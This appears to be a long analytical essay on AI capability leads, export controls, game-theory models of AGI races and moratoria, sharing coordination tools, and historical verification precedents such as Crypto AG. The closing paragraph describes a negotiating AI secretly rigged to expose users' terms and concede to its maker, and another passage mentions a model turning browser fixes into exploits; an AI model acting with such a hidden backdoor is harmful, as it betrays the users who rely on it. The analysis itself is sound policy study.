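| Years from now | Pace (points a year) | Gap (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | 112 | 4 | 33 |

After three years, the gap in points would be almost as wide as the one between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). The follower would still match each of the leader's models within four months, but until then its own models would be far weaker. The gap would also grow in months only if the follower progressed more slowly than the leader did from the same level, perhaps because it had fewer chips.

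There is little sign in the public data so far that small leads are growing quickly. Epoch AI describes the rise in the top score since September 2024 as linear, not accelerating, although Fable 5.2's record in November was above the earlier trend. Open-weight models were about three months behind in October 2025 and four in May 2026. If leads were already growing quickly, followers should have fallen much further behind.

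Followers' research also speeds up, since a four-month-old model can help them as it helped the leader. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Stealing the leader's current model would gain a follower 4 points in the first row of the table and 33 in the last, so the incentive to steal would grow with the gap. Sceptics add that new ideas must still go through procurement and production before they make a country stronger.

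However, the public data would not show an acceleration inside a company that had stopped releasing its best models. Rivals could also no longer distill those models, just as the company's lead became most valuable. I think the lack of a widening gap is decent evidence about 2026 but weak evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research.

### How governments controlled access in 2026

Governments began to influence who gets the best models, and when. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an American executive order from June that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could use top models up to 30 days before their release. According to its text, the order did not require a licence.

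On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been out for three days. Both models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A 19-day withdrawal barely changes a gap of several months. The 30 days of early access could matter more, because Fable 5.2 held the record alone for only eight days. An American negotiator could use a model for a month before any foreign government could buy it, and the foreign government might not know. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still keeping the details secret in early November.

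China proposed controls of its own on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and deploying restricted models overseas. The draft excludes access through websites and apps, as well as technology already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

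Under rules like China's, a foreign government could still use a restricted model over the internet. But it would have to send its negotiating instructions to a company that answers to the other side's government, and the events of June show how quickly a government can cut off access. A downloaded model avoids both risks, so a cautious follower might prefer an open model that is several months older.

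### Is it also a lead in bargaining?

A model that leads overall can trail in a particular field. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 points to 164 but lost to it in software engineering by 164 to 167. Hong tested six models, including the top two on the Epoch index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

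We can make a rough guess at what the gap is worth in a negotiation. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 are about 7 points apart on the Epoch index, similar to recent gaps between open and closed models. In Liang and Xu's experiment, upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 was worth 7 to 10 percentage points of the surplus. But Qwen3-Max did poorly as a seller, which suggests that such estimates won't hold for every pair of models.

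A negotiating system also needs information that no lab can supply, just as British codebreakers needed access to the right cables in 1921. Ministers have to learn how to brief it and when to overrule it.

Adopting a new model takes time, and the follower may do it faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is most likely to dominate in applying AI, because it already builds and deploys infrastructure faster. If the leader's ministries needed a year to adopt a new model and the follower's needed six months, a follower whose models were four months behind would have comparable models in use two months before the leader.

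Keeping a verification tool secret defeats its purpose, because a confidential auditor is useless until both sides trust it. Earning that trust could easily take longer than the few months that the leader's model remains the best. Both sides also need inspectors who know how to use the auditor and a procedure for settling disputes about its findings. The leader may have the better auditor for years without being able to use it on a rival.

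### Months of lead and years of talks

Arms control talks often last much longer than any of these gaps. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first agreements to limit strategic weapons from November 1969 to May 1972. At today's pace of AI progress, a follower four months behind would have had a model as good as the one the leader started with for the last 26 of those 30 months. The leader would have kept getting better models, so the follower would have been at a small disadvantage throughout, but no single model would have decided the outcome.

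A short lead matters more when the decisive part of a negotiation is also short. At the London naval conference of 1930, less than three weeks passed between the provisional agreement and Tokyo's acceptance. A government with 30 days of early access could use a new model throughout such a period. Four months might also be long enough to form a trade bloc like A and B's, which would weaken C's position long after C had caught up in AI.

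The speed of events also determines whether a lead is long enough to prevent agreement. In the ten-period example, talks failed if the follower expected to be weak for three or more periods. If a period is a year, all the measured gaps are far too short to prevent agreement. But if AI progress became so fast that a month mattered as much as a year does now, a four-month lead would be long enough to prevent it.

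A follower can also be dangerous while it is behind. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A leader that ignored such a rival because its own model was better could have its negotiating files stolen.

A follower that has to sign a deal early can protect itself by asking for a review of the terms after a year. By then it should have a model at least as good as the one the leader used, and it can rerun the negotiation to see whether it could have got better terms.

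## Does the prize for being first start a race, and does sharing it stop the race?

A prize for being first starts a race when first place is worth much more than second. Giving the loser a larger share weakens the incentive to race, but each side still has to believe that the other will hold back. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied the race to build very powerful AI, where haste could cause a disaster. Much of their reasoning also applies to a race for AI coordination tools, though the winner of that race would be unusually good at making deals.

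### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) is the standard starting point. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful winner gets 1, a disaster gives everyone 0, and a team that sees a rival succeed gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", is how much a team minds losing.

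Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *t* raises its chance of winning by *t*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *set*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, which costs it *t*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

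or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

When two teams compete with *μ* = 1 and the loser gets nothing, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, both choose full safety. With five teams, the same change cuts the risk only from 80% to 60%.

Sharing the prize also works less well if the teams know how capable they all are. With two teams, the risk is then 67% if the loser gets nothing and 42% if it gets half, because a team with a narrow lead cuts safety to stay ahead. Good forecasts of a rival's progress could therefore make a race more dangerous.

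### How much the loser must get

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice made by each of two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work. Each country decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep to a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A* and the second gets *B*. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c*.

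Accelerating against a cautious rival gains a country

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If *g* is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If *g* is less than *c*, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both accelerate. Neither wants to be the only one to accelerate, but if the other is going to, the risk exists anyway, and accelerating improves a country's own chances.

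Suppose the countries will divide 100 units, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 10. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, then accelerating gains it *g* whatever the rival does, but adds a loss of 10 only if the rival would have held back. So it holds back when 10*q* is more than *g*.

| Winner's and loser's shares | Gain from accelerating (*g*) | How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back |
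|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 30 | Certainty is not enough |
| 80, 20 | 18 | Certainty is not enough |
| 70, 30 | 12 | Certainty is not enough |
| 65, 35 | 9 | 90% |
| 60, 40 | 6 | 60% |
| 55, 45 | 3 | 30% |
| 50, 50 | 0 | No assurance needed |

Restraint becomes possible once the loser gets more than a third of the prize, and it requires less trust with each further unit the loser gets. Three of these rows match the bargains between leader and follower in the original 100-unit example. If both countries expect the winner to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keep 70, they race. If they expect to split the surplus equally, which gives the winner 55, a modest amount of trust is enough for restraint.

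Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk. Suppose instead that the shares are 60 and 40, and that both countries privately put the cost at 10, but each suspects the other of putting it at only 5. A country that put the cost at 5 would accelerate, since *g* is 6. If each thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other puts the cost at 5, both accelerate, even though both actually put it at 10. Cooperation is therefore easier when the risk is *common knowledge*, meaning that each country sees the danger, knows that the other sees it, and knows that the other knows this. A forecast that both sides trusted could help to create this common knowledge. Each country would still need verification to check that the other was keeping to the slower pace.

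The outlook is better if AGI is probably many years away. The countries then choose repeatedly whether to accelerate, and a country that accelerates today may lose years of beneficial cooperation when its rival retaliates. The threat of retaliation deters less as AGI gets closer.

### A disaster that everyone shares

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a terrible risk doesn't stop a race if the disaster hits everyone equally. In the model, two players decide whether to deploy an AGI worth *V* now or let the other go first. Deployment costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise each player loses *D*. The second player gets a share *S* of the value.

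- Going first is worth (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- Going second is worth *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Going first is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)*πV* exceeds *I*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 10, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and each player loses 200 in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, a player expects to lose 60 by going first and 100 by going second, so it deploys despite the expected loss. If each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the expected losses are 460 and 500, and going first is still better by 40.

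Sharing the prize removes this incentive. If the second player gets 40% of the value, the two positions are worth the same. A private penalty also works, because it falls on only one player and so doesn't cancel out when the two positions are compared. In this example, a penalty of 80 on a first player whose AGI turned out to be unsafe would be enough. Nobody could collect it after a catastrophe, so Tan suggests that developers deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

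These measures make the players indifferent about who goes first, but they don't make deployment a good idea. If we count both players' losses, deployment is worthwhile only once *V* reaches 420. To delay it until then, the second player's share would have to be about 48%, or the penalty would have to be 400, twice each player's loss from the disaster.

The argument assumes that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. Suppose instead that a player who waited gave its rival time to cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 40%. If the disaster meant a loss of 200, going second would be worth −80, still worse than the −60 from going first. With a loss of 1,000, going second would be worth −400, better than the −460 from going first. A large enough disaster therefore deters a player whose waiting would reduce the danger. But if a player thinks its rival is more careless, a worse disaster gives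 it more reason to go first.

Companies may face a similar trap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once enough firms compete, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. The data did not support the predicted difference between higher and lower levels of risk, as one would expect if Tan is right, but the experiment may have missed a real effect.

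### When both states prefer a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, largely because restraint does reduce the danger in their model. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and prioritise safety. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a disaster that does each state harm of size *C*. A state that pauses may still win later, and if it does, it wins safely. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the *winner's advantage*, which runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).

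If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when *C* is at least

5.2 × *W* × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

The 5.2 applies to a case where the more capable state is fairly sure to win. The table gives the minimum *C* as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Two equal states | State with a 75% chance of winning | State with a 25% chance of winning |
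|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

Both states prefer a moratorium only if *C*, the harm of a disaster relative to the benefit of a safe win, is above both of their thresholds. Whether they both do usually depends on the state that is behind, because it has more to gain by cutting corners. If the winner takes everything, that state will join a moratorium only if it thinks a disaster would be nearly three times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, it will join even if it thinks a disaster would be slightly less bad than a safe win would be good.

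A state needs far more fear to pause while the other races. For two equal states, *C* would have to be 8.9 when *W* is 1, or 3.9 when *W* is 0.5. Between the lower and higher thresholds, it is stable for both states to pause and also for both to race, so they again need to trust each other. More uncertainty about who would win also makes pausing easier. When Roussel and colleagues double it, the lower threshold for equal states falls from 1.6 to 0.8 in the winner-takes-all case, because a sprint is less likely to decide who wins.

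They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This is fairly weak evidence about *C*, because a government can fund a safety institute and still want to win. In the model, each state also chooses only once, and the race ends at the first success. In reality, the loser might still build its own superintelligence, perhaps less carefully.

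### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers could agree on a pace instead of a complete stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

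If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, moving at the speed of safety research is stable and racing is not. At levels in between, both patterns are stable. The firms often keep to the slower pace because each threatens to speed up if the other does.

That threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. Suppose a company at full speed gains 14 points a year on the Epoch index, and two companies have agreed to gain only 7 each. One secretly goes at full speed, and its rival sees each model only when it is deployed. If deployment comes three months after development, the cheat is nearly 2 points ahead when the rival finds out. If it comes a year after, the cheat is 7 points ahead. The rival then speeds up too, but only to the same speed, so the cheat keeps its lead.

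Fudenberg and Koh prove that, over a range of moderate risks, the agreement can hold only up to a certain delay. When the risk is high enough, the agreement can hold however long the delay is, because a firm that expects its rival to keep to the safe pace prefers to do the same, even without the threat of retaliation. They suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators track what firms have built but not released. A confidential AI auditor could do similar work.

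This model may overstate the reward for cheating, because it assumes that the rival can never close the gap while the cheater keeps going at full speed. In practice, followers have copied leaders within months. On the other hand, it also assumes that a company earns nothing from a hidden AI system until it deploys it. A company that used a hidden system to speed up its own research would have a stronger reason to cheat.

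Seeing a rival's behaviour sooner can make a race worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop for good but fear that the other never will. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. At intermediate levels, somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first, but much faster detection makes stopping stable again.

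The effect of information on a race depends on what it reveals. A team has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, and a reason to keep an agreement if the rival can see it being broken. The same auditor might reveal both a team's progress and its violations. Tan expects verification to ease a race while both sides are far from deployment, but to intensify it once it shows that one of them is nearly ready, unless they have also agreed to share the prize.

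### A large prize that speed does not win

A big prize starts a race only if speed helps to win it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the size of the prize from the reward for speed. Gan's model covers the period from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A laboratory that gets there earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three.

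| What determines the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed counts half as much towards the prize | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed does not count towards the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

The prize is equally large in every row, but the third row is riskier than the fourth because each laboratory takes account of only a third of the danger it creates. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete.

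These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, and Gan chose the reward for speed so that the model would reproduce the assumed race. The model is more useful for comparing policies. For example, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, and in the model it doesn't slow the race.

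### When the prize is the ability to make deals

Most of these models end when the winner collects the prize. But the winner of a race for coordination tools would be better than anyone else at reaching and enforcing agreements, and could use that ability to end the wider race in AI.

Sharing a way to enforce AI agreements could lower the stakes of being first. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The first country to build a trustworthy way to enforce one could offer it to its rival, and both would escape a dangerous race. Coming second would then be far from a disaster, so the loser would have less reason for preventive action.

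However, a benefit that both sides share does little to change the incentive to be first. In the example with 100 units, the gain from accelerating depends on the difference between the winner's share and the loser's. If the winner made an agreement worth 10 extra units to each country, their shares would rise from 70 and 30 to 80 and 40, and the difference would still be 40. The extra units cancel out, much as the shared disaster did in Tan's model. They discourage recklessness only to the extent that a disaster would destroy them too, since both countries would then have more to lose.

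The same ability could also raise the stakes. A lead in AI models lasts only months, but an agreement made during it can last for decades. A winner that could enforce agreements perfectly could also enforce unfair ones, such as a treaty that stopped the loser from ever developing comparable tools. The loser would then never catch up, so it could not demand new terms. If governments expect this, the winner's advantage is close to 1. Rendall and colleagues think such fears could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

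I think the second argument is stronger for general AI than for the coordination tools. A country gains little from having an auditor first until its rival trusts that auditor. A somewhat better negotiator was worth only 2 or 3 units by the earlier estimate. And a government that rushed out a negotiating system that broke its limits, or an auditor that was easy to fool, would suffer much of the harm itself, and that kind of harm does deter haste. But better negotiators come from the same general models as better weapons, so a government that wants one may end up racing for both.

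Two equal rivals could try to agree on how to share the prize before either knows who will win. In the 100-unit example, each can expect 50 units if both hold back but only 40 if both accelerate, so both would gain by agreeing to give the winner 55 and the loser 45 and keeping to the slower pace. But the winner would later be tempted to take 70, and the rivals are still racing to build the tools that could hold it to that promise. They would first have to develop at least a simple version of those tools together.

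## Would releasing the tools to everyone, or sharing them with a rival, change the outcome?

Sharing the tools would change the outcome if the follower could check that they weren't rigged and could keep using them after talks broke down. A tool the leader can switch off or monitor may leave the follower worse off than having no tool.

### Four ways to share

A leader with a new coordination tool could publish it for anyone to download, or sell access to any customer. It could also give its rival a free copy before talks begin, or the two could develop the tool together and each keep a copy.

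These policies change how much the leader gains from building the tool. In the 100-unit example, if half of all talks again fail without the tools, the leader averages 47.5 units and the follower 37.5. A leader that keeps the tool to itself might close every deal and take the whole surplus, ending up with 70 units, a gain of 22.5. If the leader shares the tool, every deal closes at 55 and 45, so the leader gains only 7.5.

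| Policy | Follower's no-deal outcome | Follower's reason to trust the tool | Most the leader would spend to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Rises, as other countries' may too | Independent experts can examine it | 7.5 |
| Sale to all, at a price of 5 | Rises only while the seller keeps providing access | Weak if the tool runs on the seller's computers | 12.5 |
| Gift before talks | Rises if the follower gets its own copy | Weak unless the follower can take it apart | 7.5 |
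| Joint development | Rises if each keeps a copy | Strong, because both know how it works | 7.5, with up to 7.5 more from the follower |

The tool raises the pair's combined total from 85 units to 100, so it is worth building if it costs less than 15. Under joint development, each side pays half the cost and gains 7.5, so both would agree to build it whenever it is worth building. A leader that planned to give the tool away would refuse to build it at a cost of 10, while one that planned to keep it would pay 20 for a tool that adds only 15 units, because it would also take units from the follower.

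Buying the tool may leave the follower no better off. It gets 45 with the tool and 30 if only the leader has it, so it would pay up to 15, and at that price it still ends up with 30. The leader has a reason to charge less only if keeping the tool to itself causes problems. For example, if a follower that suspects it faces a superior negotiator walks out of a quarter of the talks, the leader averages 62.5 by keeping the tool but gets 65 by selling it for 10. The follower then gets 35, which is more than 30 but still less than it averaged before anyone had the tool.

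The incentive problem is probably mild for negotiation and forecasting systems, because companies will build capable general models anyway, but it is more serious for the confidential auditor. Forethought expects commercial demand to drive adoption of negotiating tools, but thinks monitoring tools may need public or charitable money, because they require large early investments and many of the benefits go to people who didn't fund them.

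### A tool the leader can switch off

A tool improves the follower's no-deal outcome only if the follower still has it when there is no deal. Suppose a good negotiating system would raise the follower's no-deal outcome from 30 to 36 by helping it strike better bargains with other countries. If the follower had its own copy, it would end up with 48 instead of 45 after splitting the surplus equally with the leader.

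If the follower rents the system from a company in the leader's country, the leader can cut off access as soon as talks collapse. The follower's no-deal outcome then stays at 30, or even falls. A foreign ministry that had let its own trade negotiators go might be left with 26, and an equal split would then give it 43, less than if it had never rented the system. Washington forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, so such a cutoff is a realistic possibility.

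Open release also gives the tools to the follower's potential partners, which makes it easier for countries left out of a bloc to form their own. Sharing the tools with a single rival helps smaller countries less, and two great powers that developed a negotiating tool together might use it to make deals that harm everyone else.

### The same model, with unequal results

Publishing a model doesn't give everyone the same power. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways access to AI agents can differ. *Availability* is whether someone can use an agent at all. *Quality* covers the agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the databases and software it can access, and its disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. *Quantity* is how many agents someone can run at once.

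Open release mostly solves the problem of availability. Anyone can download the model, but running it well takes chips and engineers, so Sharp and colleagues argue that open models move the barriers instead of removing them. Suppose two rival governments use the same model to negotiate with 40 countries that are deciding which of their blocs to join, and each negotiation occupies one team of agents for a week. A government that can run 40 teams finishes in a week, while one that can run only ten needs four weeks, and by then many of the countries may have signed with its rival.

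Advantages in the quality and quantity of agents can also compound. Two users with identical agents may get different results because one gives better instructions, and a wealthy government would probably have better private data for its agents to consult.

Companies that sell to everyone can still deliberately give some buyers weaker tools. They already charge more for better versions, and Sharp and colleagues warn that governments could go further. American export controls have already led manufacturers to make less powerful chips for some markets, and companies might similarly offer foreigners "export versions" of their agents, with weaker planning or a ban on certain actions. A follower that bought one might wrongly believe it had caught up.

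Extra computing power may add less and less on many tasks, so a cheap agent could be good enough and these gaps would matter less. In a negotiation over one price, the hundredth copy of a model would probably add little. The gap should matter more in a contest to organise dozens of countries, or in a treaty with hundreds of linked terms.

### Should one side lead?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a well-known case for democracies having a lead in AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he describes a coalition of democracies that uses AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offers AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. This became known as the "entente" strategy.

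Amodei still holds most of this view. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. The advantages of joining and the disadvantages of staying out should both grow steadily. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

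Making membership more attractive fits the definition of a cooperative outcome, but making life outside worse, as happens to country C in the trade-bloc example, does not. Amodei would presumably answer that some outsiders are dangerous. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against AI-driven drones or cyberattacks, and that the leader might pull away for good by using AI to build better AI. He therefore wants to make sure no authoritarian state gets powerful AI first. He also doubts that a balance between powers would be enough, since each could still use AI to repress its own people.

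By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was also calling for some cooperation with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sets out a three-part plan, the last part of which is trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) combines this with firm export controls and welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. So he would exchange warnings with a rival but not the means of building stronger models.

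Amodei goes much further towards equal access inside the United States. He suggests that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should be able to use AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. A country that is behind in AI could make the same argument about a treaty negotiation. The parallel is imperfect because a country, unlike a citizen in court, could also use the AI to build missiles.

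His company follows a similar policy. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape the rules that govern it. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that Anthropic bars access from China and from companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. This is the opposite of selling to everyone. Anthropic loses customers as a result, but it also favours chip controls, which hold back some of its competitors.

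The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he says that some people privately call it "hegemony" and that it would harm American security, whatever one thinks of its ethics. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control AI smarter than humans, so a race to build it could end with every country losing.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) comes closer to defending a balance. Bauschard agrees that democracies need enough capability to deter attacks, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming lead. This is a serious problem for the entente strategy, because a country that is behind and expects to stay weak for a long time may choose to fight first. A balance avoids that problem, but someone has to maintain it as each new model shifts it, and the leading country would have to slow down or share.

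In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good, because more people can use and build on what already exists. In the longer term, he worried that publishing source code and scientific results would narrow the gap between competitors, so that anyone who paused for safety would lose the race. He was more confident in the benefits of openness about safety methods and about what a developer's AI is meant to do. This distinction applies well to coordination tools, because publishing an auditing tool mainly helps people check agreements, while publishing its underlying model may also speed up weapons research.

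Forethought cares more about how a tool is designed than about who has it first. It thinks speeding up coordination technology in general is risky, because the same tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. It wants to speed up versions that are hard to abuse, such as transparent facilitation. It sees wide access to charter tech as a safeguard, because if everyone can find loopholes in a constitution, somebody can close them before a would-be dictator uses them.

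### A lock, and the promise of a shield

The United States has sometimes wanted its main rival to have a safety technology. In the early 1960s it began fitting nuclear weapons with *permissive action links*, locks that keep a weapon from working without the right code. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the effort in a public speech in December 1962, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to do the same. A locked Soviet warhead was safer for Americans too, because a rogue officer or a thief could not set it off. The lock also did little to help the Soviet Union win a war.

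The disclosure had almost no downside, because the United States explained the purpose of the locks without requiring the Soviet Union to install anything American. The Soviet Union later had locking devices of its own, though it is hard to know how much the American example influenced them.

Handing over the device itself is harder. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, a 2007 New York Times article by Sanger and Broad, reported that the United States considered sharing its nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. It decided not to, partly for legal reasons, and gave Pakistan other security equipment instead. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

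Ronald Reagan made a much bolder offer, to share missile defence with the Soviet Union. He hoped to calm Soviet leaders' fear that a working American shield would let the United States strike first and then block a weakened retaliation. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told him that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union equipment for oil wells or dairies. Gorbachev thought that sharing missile defence would be a "second American revolution". The summit ended without an agreement, chiefly because Reagan refused to confine his programme to the laboratory for ten years.

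Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt the offer even if Reagan was sincere. Nobody had built the shield, so there was nothing to inspect or hand over. Reagan would leave office long before it was ready, and his successor could cancel the offer. A promise to share a tool later has the same weakness as a promise of restraint. An AI company or government that says it will share its auditor once the auditor is finished should expect similar doubts.

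### Measuring each other's bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union did better when they tried out verification methods together. A treaty they had signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They also disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans favoured burying a cable close to the bomb and calculating the bomb's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, while the Soviets preferred distant earthquake sensors.

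In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. Each side could compare the measurement methods on both explosions. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December.

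In another experiment, in July 1989, American scientists boarded the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, on a visit arranged by a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990), Fetter and colleagues reported that their detector picked up the radiation of a real warhead through its launch tube. But a detector that sensitive can also reveal how a warhead is built, which no government wants foreign inspectors to learn.

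Britain and Norway began working on that problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors learn how its warheads were designed. The two countries developed an *information barrier*, a box that measures the radiation from an object and shows only a green or a red light. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed state and the British playing the inspectors. A harmless radioactive source stood in for the warhead.

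The owner of the warhead fears that the measuring box will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to give a passing result. Designing the box together addresses both fears, because each side knows what every component is for. The inspector can also bring two identical boxes and let the owner choose one to use and one to take apart. Neither side can then tamper with only the box that makes the measurement.

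These cases favour joint development, but the conditions were easier than they would be for AI. Britain and Norway are allies. The American and Soviet governments already wanted the test treaty to work, so the experiment may have been a result of their improving relations as well as a cause. The equipment was also simple enough for an expert to understand completely. An AI auditor contains billions of numbers that nobody can read like a circuit diagram, and inspecting a spare copy may not reveal a hidden fault.

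### Cipher machines built to be read

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect their diplomatic and military messages. Greg Miller's 2020 Washington Post investigation, *The intelligence coup of the century*, revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read the messages. West Germany left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

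The customers, including Egypt, got a product that worked as advertised against everyone except its secret owners. During the 1978 Camp David peace talks, which the United States mediated between Egypt and Israel, American intelligence was reading President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo, and he could not know it. The talks still led to a peace treaty, so a rigged tool doesn't necessarily prevent a deal.

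Suspicion alone didn't protect buyers. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina came to believe that Britain had been reading its messages. A Crypto AG representative assured Argentine officials that an outdated device was to blame and that the main machines were secure, and Argentina kept buying them. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, so the scheme did the most harm to countries that couldn't build their own machines or didn't distrust foreign ones enough to avoid them.

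A leader could do the same with a negotiating system. If the follower's ministers typed their minimum terms into a service that the leader's companies ran, the leader could read those terms without stealing anything. The leader could also train the model to concede slightly too early whenever it negotiated with the leader's delegate. Users may not notice a small loss, as the participants in Project Deal showed.

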